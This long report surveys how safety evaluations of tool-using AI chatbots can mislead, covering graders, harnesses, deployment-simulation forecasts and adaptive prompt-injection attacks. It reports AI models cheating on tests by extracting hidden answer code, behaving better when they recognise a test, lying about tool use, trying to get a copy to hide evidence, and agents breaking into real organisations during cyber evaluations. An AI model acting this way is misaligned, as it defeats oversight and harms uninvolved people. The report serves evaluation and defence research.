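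The choice of sandbox can also change which model looks safest. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four sets of tests and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They got 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from no agreement. The rankings differ partly because the tests address different risks, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still follow malicious instructions on a web page. Four sets of tests are also too few to rule out some underlying agreement. But if a developer reports results from only one set, those results give little reason to expect good results on the others.

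### Live services

Test environments are usually tidier than real use. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests automatically, acknowledges that its simulated environments can't fully reproduce ambiguous situations, unreliable tools, or the conflict between finishing a task and respecting a safety rule. The first two arise on their own in real services.

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025) comes somewhat closer to real use. It connects agents to 604 real tools across 32 applications and starts from realistic data instead of an almost empty account. Its instructions are deliberately short and vague, so the agent has to work out what the user wants. Scripts check the result. But it tests whether agents can do the work, so a developer would have to add hostile content and forbidden actions to learn much about safety.

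WASP (Evtimov and colleagues, 2025), which exposes web agents to prompt injection, is the only set of safety tests that Li and colleagues class as live. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often failed to finish the attacker's task because they lacked the ability, which Evtimov and colleagues called "security by incompetence". This protection will weaken as models improve, so a low rate of completed attacks may be a poor guide to the next version's safety.

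Li and colleagues conclude that more realistic tests consistently find more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones covering similar risks. If so, most published failure rates are too low. But only five of the 40 sets of tests used containerised or live environments, and these also differ from the rest in their tasks and scoring, so the size of any correction is uncertain. ToolEmu's false alarms, by contrast, raise its measured failure rate.

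Testing on live websites has limits too. If a website changes between two runs, testers can't tell whether the chatbot or the site caused a different result. A tester's account also lacks the years of mail, saved cards and half-forgotten permissions that a real user's account has. Most importantly, testers can't freely plant hostile instructions on other people's sites or let the chatbot spend strangers' money, so the tests with the most at stake tend to stay in the sandbox.

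### How scoring goes wrong

A realistic session is of little use if the grader misjudges it. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared several graders on the same sessions, in which agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. One grader was a program. Most of the tools return the same result for the same call, so the program could work out what a correct session should contain. It checked whether the agent had called the right tools with the right data and made the right changes, and whether the values in the agent's answer came from the tools. Others were a vote of three language models, which judged the final answer against a stored reference, and a crude search for matching text.

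Three ways of scoring 306 Gemini 2.0 Flash sessions gave very different success rates: 5.6% from checking the tool calls, 29.4% from model judges, and 63.4% from text search. The agent ran no tools in 94% of these sessions. In about half, it invented a result, and the answer often looked plausible because it named the right city or event.

Gurram then introduced errors on purpose. A program changed one detail in an agent's first tool call before the tool ran, such as replacing London with Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of sessions, with and without the change, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% (22.0 percentage points) when measured by the tool-call check, but by only 2.5 points when measured by the model judges. Testers who relied on the judges would have concluded that a faulty plugin has little effect on how often answers are wrong.

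Human graders had the same trouble. Three people labelled 100 of the sessions and agreed closely, but the tool-call check disagreed with their majority label in 18 cases. Gurram recomputed the correct tool results, which supported the check in 16 of these cases and the graders in none. The other two were unclear. Graders can agree closely because they all lack the same information.

The judges did poorly mainly because the stored references described the task, for instance "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and did not give the right temperature. Judges who could see the tool calls and results might have done much better, so the experiment is evidence against grading final answers without records more than against model judges in general. One independent researcher ran it, on older models. The very low score for Gemini 2.0 Flash depended on the surrounding software, which ended a session before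 running the tool if the model wrote its call and its final answer together.

Fixed scoring rules also produce errors. Soni (2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in *ToolFailBench* and compared a fixed rule with a majority vote of the rule and two model judges. Soni added the judges partly because the rule could miss a correct answer that was worded differently. On tasks that needed tools, the best model used them properly 80.67% of the time under the rule and 86.33% under the vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked below Qwen3.5-9B under the rule but above it under the vote.

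Checking only the final records can also misjudge a session. In the human version of tau-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that users considered 70.6% of the sessions marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. An agent that rightly refuses a request can look the same in the database as one that gives up. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that reaches the correct final state through unsafe conduct. It refunds the right charge, in the right amount, without checking that the charge was a duplicate. With the next customer, it might refund a charge that isn't a duplicate. In a safety test, the grader therefore needs the full record of calls and results as well as the outcome. Without all of this, testers should assume that the grader misses a substantial share of failures and raise their upper bound on the failure rate to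 match.

### Surrounding software and compute budget

A model reaches its tools through software that testers call the harness, which also supplies instructions, retries failed steps and controls what information the model keeps during a long task. OpenAI's guide *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) treats the harness and the compute budget as part of the result. It cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the test did not establish the agents' maximum performance.

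Lin and colleagues ran five models on the same 570 cases with two harnesses each, one associated with the model's family and one that all five shared. Compared with the shared harness, the family harness changed the success rate by between −6.8 and +4.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3.8's success rate differed by only 2.8 points, but the two harnesses led to different outcomes in 134 of the 570 cases. A developer that tests the model with one harness and releases it with another therefore changes which sessions fail, even if the overall rate stays about the same.

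The right test harness depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI distinguishes between finding out what a model can do at its best, comparing models under equal conditions, and testing whether safeguards withstand a determined attacker. Tests of peak ability and of safeguards call for the strongest setup that a capable user or attacker might plausibly have. To measure how often a product fails in ordinary use, it seems more sensible to test it exactly as the public will get it, with the same memory, permissions and retries. OpenAI's guide doesn't settle how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave. It also notes that a harness built for longer tasks may change which unintended behaviours testers need to watch for.

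### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The clues may be an invented company name, an oddly convenient password or a moral dilemma that seems too neat. If the model behaves better once it notices them, the test understates how often it will fail in real use.

To measure models' awareness of being tested, Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked them to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test looks more like a test to the model than a randomly chosen real session does. Guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, reached 0.83, and people reached 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to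 spot in agent transcripts than in chats, so tests of tool-using chatbots may be easier to recognize than tests of chat alone. Still, a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted.

Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did this with GPT-5.5. To see whether the model would deliberately underperform, Apollo told it that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of otherwise similar samples without that incentive. The scores alone can't show whether GPT-5.5 had no tendency to underperform or answered correctly because it recognised the test.

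Models that remark on being tested may behave well only because the most obvious tests are also the easiest to pass. To find out whether awareness itself changes behaviour, researchers have to vary the awareness while keeping the scenario the same. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by intervening on the models' written reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, when the reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. The researchers had also trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, which cut its rate of such actions from 13% to 0.4%. Because awareness itself affects behaviour, some of that improvement may not carry over to sessions the model believes are real.

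A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and fails at rate u when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the test sessions, the testers observe a failure rate of only

(1 − a)u

If a model recognises 52% of tests, the figure from Apollo's test, its true failure rate is about twice the observed one. If the testers see no failures in 10,000 sessions, only 4,800 of them count as evidence, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.06%. If the model recognises 99% of the tests, only 100 sessions count and the bound is 3%. These estimates are close to a worst case because they assume the model never fails when it recognises a test. But nobody knows precisely how many tests a model recognises, since it may recognise one without writing that it has.

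Some test results are still useful when a model suspects it is being tested. If it misbehaves despite that suspicion, that is strong evidence of a problem. Many failures in ordinary use are also unintentional, such as misreading a date, and knowing about the test may do little to prevent them. OpenAI argues that reporting Apollo's scores together with the signs of awareness gives readers more information than either alone. That seems right, but it helps most when the test finds failures. Awareness weakens clean results, which are the ones a developer would like to base a release on. Williams and colleagues replay real conversations, which is attractive partly because a tester did not write the openings.

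### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

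METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. The same sessions therefore gave estimates more than twentyfold apart, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

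Each treatment has some merit, because a model that cheats leaves open whether it can do the task as intended. METR had already encountered a milder version of this problem when it tested GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that discounting successes from cheating reduced that estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to look outside the test. It relied largely on other scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

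If a chatbot gets round a restriction to finish the user's task, testers judging a plugin platform's safety should record an unauthorised outcome, however good the work. Recording the session as a success or discarding it would remove from the results the failure they are looking for.

METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents in internal use, and OpenAI had shared them, which suggests that it would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reasoned about the evaluation environment, and in some incidents had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR said that a traditional evaluation before release can't show whether a model is merely getting better at evading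 its monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### When a realistic test does harm

Testers could avoid many of these problems by using real services and real accounts, but several tests of the ability to attack computer systems showed the risks in the summer of 2026. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two cases. In one, AISI had deliberately given agents internet access to make conditions closer to those of a real attacker, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and affected real outside accounts and services, and the rest involved another company's models. The test began on 25 July, and AISI noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

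The second case occurred at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular meant to isolate its test from the internet, but a model broke into a real website, apparently treating the site as part of the exercise. Irregular has found no effect beyond the site's data, though its audit was unfinished when OpenAI published its account in August.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had also broken into real organisations during tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

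The largest incident was in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during another security evaluation. METR found in an August report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Their main motive appeared to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. Agents could exploit the scoring system, and this weakness, which had also spoiled METR's measurement in June, contributed to the attack.

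These tests provide little evidence about how often an ordinary chatbot would do such things, because the testers had asked the models to attack computer systems and, in AISI's and Irregular's tests, had also reduced the safeguards. They show that a test can harm people who never agreed to take part, and that its designers may not know where its boundary lies until an agent has crossed it. More capable models increase both this risk and the need for realistic tests.

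*ForesightSafety-SAGE* includes a plan for approaching real use in stages. Testers first add uncertainty and broken tools to the simulator. They then move selected scenarios to closed copies of real applications, and finally to a few real workflows under monitoring, where a person must approve any action with serious consequences. This limits the harm at each stage, but the approvals also change what the test measures. If a person stops every bad payment, the test shows how often the chatbot proposes one, but not how many would go through once the approvals are left to users, who are busier and less suspicious than testers.

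## Forecasting misbehaviour from records of past conversations

Deployment simulation replays real past conversations with an unreleased model. The test starts from realistic situations, and no user sees or is harmed by the new replies. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. This is probably the most direct test yet of whether trials can predict a chatbot's behaviour. The forecasts usually predicted large changes, but some predicted rates were badly wrong.

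### From old conversations to a forecast

To forecast how often a new model will misbehave, OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model and cuts each conversation off after the sampled message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Another language model grades the replies using fixed instructions for each known kind, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's replies to users, and the researchers compare the share it flags with the forecast.

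Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a museum's opening hours, then asked whether the museum opens on public holidays. The new model answers the second question. If it claims to have checked the museum's website without doing so, the grader records a lie about tool use.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, held with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. It forecast the behaviour of the last three models, using the openings of conversations with each one's predecessor. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are forms of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's result. None of the 20 is an unauthorised payment or email, so even perfect forecasts would leave out some of the worst things a tool-using chatbot can do.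 The rates are also per reply, so the failure rate for a session with ten replies can be up to ten times as high.

### Large changes and new misbehaviour

OpenAI already compared models before release using a set of challenging prompts, taken from past conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts and the simulation both cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

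Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were ties. No model produced extremist content in response to these prompts, so they predicted no change, while the real rate rose eighteenfold, fell by more than half and then rose again. Without the ties, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation still did better, but by less than the headline figures suggest, and on few cases.

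Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each release, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's post announcing the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

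Lying about tools matters a great deal on a plugin platform, and the simulation forecast its rate in GPT-5.4 much more accurately than using the GPT-5.2 rate would have. The grader had flagged it in 65 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 198 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 207, about three times the GPT-5.2 rate.

Williams and colleagues found afterwards that an audit of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have revealed one new misbehaviour before release. The model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. This was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in these releases. But it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer behaviour.

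For GPT-5.4, researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and they found none. The prediction assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any that appeared ten times among about 700,000 sampled conversations. Requiring ten appearances makes the threshold nearly seven times as high as the rule of three would give. A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur almost 30 times in a million replies.

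### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest possible forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues expected the simulation to beat this for GPT-5.4, and it didn't. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is q, the penalty per reply is

−(K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)) / N

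The simulation had the smaller penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly larger (p = 0.66).

The simulation made two large errors that outweighed its successes. It underestimated fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. It forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies, less than half the real rate of 322, while the old rate of 268 would have been a fairly close forecast. It also forecast that calculator hacking would fall from 11 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

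Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted the real rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about large changes. But selecting those cases favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong in all of them. Developers also can't know which rates will change that much before release, when they have to decide which forecast to believe.

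The team publicly registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The second set was therefore blind to the outcome, though OpenAI had not produced it entirely before release.

After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and a programming error had weakened the forecasts from the challenging prompts. Correcting either mistake made the simulation look worse by comparison, and they published all three versions of the analysis. The p-values below give the chance of seeing an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation had no real advantage.

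| Version of the analysis | Simulation against old rates | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts with the updated simulation, outcome unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final version, with mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts registered before release did not beat either alternative at the usual 5% significance level. The final version beats the challenging prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome.

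### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people start asking the new model different things. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own public conversations with GPT-5.4. Let A be its rate of misbehaviour on openings from GPT-5.2 conversations, B its rate on openings from its own conversations, and C its real rate in public use. Then

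A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

The ratio A/B measures the error caused by the change in traffic, and B/C measures the error caused by faults in the environment. These errors can partly cancel. If old openings made a behaviour look 1.5 times as common as it is, and the environment made it look half as common, the forecast would be only 25% too low, which would hide two errors of 50% each.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from that used to serve the public, a difference they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. However, the estimate for traffic comes from successive models in the same product, and a release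 that gave the chatbot new abilities could change what people ask much more.

Traffic also changed while a single model was in use. Many rates varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Sampling only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts. However, OpenAI was also adjusting the model's standing instructions during those weeks, which could explain some of the variation.

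### Tools that depend on outside state

Replaying a conversation is harder when the reply involves tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls in one turn, and their results depend on files, networks and services that have changed since the original session. Testers can rarely recreate all of these as they were, and letting the unreleased model act on live systems could do harm.

To get round this, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, as ToolEmu does, but gave it access to much more information. They used about 120,000 sessions between OpenAI's employees and its coding agent, Codex. The imitating model could see the original session, so it could return the recorded result whenever the new model made the same call. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past calls and their results, and read network services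 without changing them.

The researchers then showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the instructions of both the judge and the imitating model, so the result was not simply due to a poorly instructed judge. But the judge might still miss a detail that changes what the agent does. Stronger evidence is that GPT-5.4, replayed on its own coding sessions, misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. OpenAI described the differences as "just about, within error bars".

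Third-party plugins would be harder to imitate. Suppose that in the original session the old model looked up a flight and stopped, and in the replay the new model books it. The record contains no result for the booking, the airline's code runs on the airline's servers, and read-only access can't show what a purchase would have returned. The imitating model therefore has to invent a result exactly when the new model does something the old one did not. The *EnvSimBench* results showed that language models are worst at imitating calls that change something.

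### Whether the model notices the replay

Real openings also give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each of the model's sessions came from a test or from real use. The copy classed 98.9% to 100% of sessions from conventional test sets as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI's post, 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of the real conversations it misjudged involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

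The team also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about oversight. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of sessions from two groups of alignment tests. On every measure, replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

This removes one reason to distrust a clean result, at least for chat. It doesn't explain why the simulation beat the challenging prompts, since those also come from real conversations. The simulation more likely did better because it samples ordinary use instead of picking difficult cases.

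### Forecasting without OpenAI's records

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because the conversations are private, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between volunteers and older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave more often, the WildChat forecasts were right in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

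An outsider usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and some kinds of misbehaviour are hard to judge without it. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

WildChat is much less useful for forecasting misbehaviour involving tools. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) reported errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, including lying about tools. The exact size of the difference is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour they tracked. However, a separate statistical score also showed significantly worse forecasts. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled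 have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes test scenarios, for the 11 models covered by both. Sheahan and Carroll were unsure why. Both methods may detect the same ordinary faults, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledged that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models.

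The Brazilian bank Nubank has tested a related method on a tool-using chatbot that handles card deliveries. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) simulated both the customers and the tools, and used past conversations only to set up the simulation. They compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four released versions of the chatbot. The simulated and real failure scores were highly correlated across the versions, but four data points are weak evidence.

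Nubank later used the simulation to choose a new model, which raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points in a live trial. This shows that an imperfect simulation can help to pick a better product. But Nubank tried only the candidates that had passed the simulation, so the trial can't show how well the simulation identifies bad ones. The simulation also used imitation tools that bypassed the bank's own systems, so it would have missed a fault in those systems that sent a card to the wrong address.

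### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

The next release after the study offered a chance to check a forecast published in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, contains forecasts based on GPT-5.4 conversations. OpenAI described these forecasts as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, it had changed its simulation so much that the forecasts could not be fairly compared with the real GPT-5.5 rates, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

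OpenAI forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models in the same way. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from how OpenAI measured the rates.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another so that any bias they share cancels out. This estimates the change between models better than the absolute rate. OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with a 40% rise in sexual content. It also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of a factor of 1.2. This is a clear improvement, but it covers only the error from the simulated environment, not the additional error from changes in traffic. OpenAI said it would prioritise checking past forecasts in future system cards, which would require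 it to keep running the old measuring procedure after building a better one.

OpenAI has also used replayed coding sessions to judge the risk of letting its own staff use a new model. It rated the severity of misbehaviour in these sessions from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, but almost always at low severity. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI reported about half as many higher-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

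These counts depend on what the grader can recognise. The GPT-5.5 card describes a test in which OpenAI removed a known kind of misbehaviour from the grader's instructions to imitate a new kind. The grader still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed levels 3 and 4, so they would probably have missed many cases of a serious new behaviour.

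Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release doesn't show whether the grader is missing cases, because the same grader produces both figures. If it misses half the cases before release and half after, the forecast will still look accurate. Several of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour also require the grader to find evidence of intent in the model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If less evidence of intent appears in models' written reasoning, the measured rates could fall without any improvement in behaviour.

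### Sessions missing from the records

The ChatGPT study excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, Enterprise accounts, API use and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. It analysed coding sessions separately, and only those of employees. On a plugin platform, these exclusions may well leave out many of the riskiest sessions, such as those in which an employee connects a company's mail and documents.

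Old records also contain no requests for tools that did not yet exist. If a developer adds a payment plugin, the recorded conversation openings still come from people who knew that the chatbot could not pay for anything. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works after a sudden change in what a model can do. To find failures that emerge only in real use, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposed looking at how users respond.

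In the main study, the replay also stopped after one reply. If the new model asked for a password, the test ended before the user could supply it. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments, but the study measured kinds of misbehaviour that a grader can recognise in a single reply, while a harmful purchase may take many messages to arrange.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost five times a day. OpenAI therefore continues to use red-teaming and targeted tests for rare and severe harms.

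The records include attacks that people tried on the old model, and replaying them shows whether the new model resists the same words. An attacker who failed would normally read the refusal and try something else, but a recorded attack can't change in response to the new model.

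## Attackers who adapt to the safeguards

A low failure rate against recorded attacks may show only that the safeguards block familiar examples, because the developer may have trained the model on similar attacks or built a filter that catches them. An adaptive attacker studies the safeguards and changes the attack until it works.

Researchers measure this danger by the attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attacked scenarios in which at least one of a stated number of attempts succeeds. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each scenario and succeeds once in each, the rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

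### Known attacks and new ones

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares existing attacks with new ones. It uses "hijacking" to mean prompt injection through material an agent reads while it works, such as an email or a file. The tests ran in AgentDojo, the sandbox with office, banking and travel tasks. The agent used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's own attacks.

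Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI developed new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. Against the same model, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Somebody who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly misjudged the model. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so the red-teamers had not simply fitted them to particular test cases. Newer models resist attacks far better.

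Published defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two defences that use extra instructions or markers to keep the model on the user's task let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's stock attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against a model trained to resist injections from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks also beat three of four injection filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

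Another defence relied partly on attackers not knowing how it worked. Automated search beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it, so secrecy helped but not enough to rely on.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, ready-made attacks never succeeded, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Reaching 100% was easier for the participants as a group because only one of them had to succeed in each case. However, anyone can attack a chatbot that is open to the public, including the most skilled attackers.

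These experiments show that people can break the defences, but not how hard it would be for a criminal to do so. The researchers assumed attackers with plenty of computing power. When they attacked the filters, they could also see each filter's confidence score, which a real product might well hide. Their main lesson, that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it is robust, doesn't depend on those advantages. The rule of three doesn't help here, because an adaptive attacker deliberately makes future sessions differ from the tested ones, so even 10,000 failed attacks are weak evidence that a new kind of attack would fail.

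### The arithmetic of persistence

The formula for the testers' chance of seeing a rare failure also gives an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. The attacker can also keep trying long after the testers have stopped.

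Real attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts keep succeeding in some and never succeed in others, which makes the measured rate rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes the rate rise faster.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, measured how the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 rises with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rate of its "very strong" attacks as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The success rate also rose less than independence would predict when CAISI repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average rose from 57%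 to 80%, while independent attempts at 57% would have succeeded almost every time.

An attacker who can switch between scenarios may still be likely to succeed, even when repeated attempts break fewer scenarios than the formula predicts. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time in one scenario and never in nine others, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts in each, the attacker has broken 10% of the scenarios, far below the 63% the formula predicts. But ten attempts in each, 100 in all, give a 65% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who already knows the weak scenario needs only ten attempts for the same chance. A flattening curve is therefore reassuring mainly when the attacker has to stick to one target.

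CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was one of the more successful attacks and one of the most damaging. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each task as well as the average.

### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan held a month-long contest, with $171,800 in prizes, to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated scenarios. The agents ran on 22 models, some not yet public. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on all the behaviours the attackers targeted.

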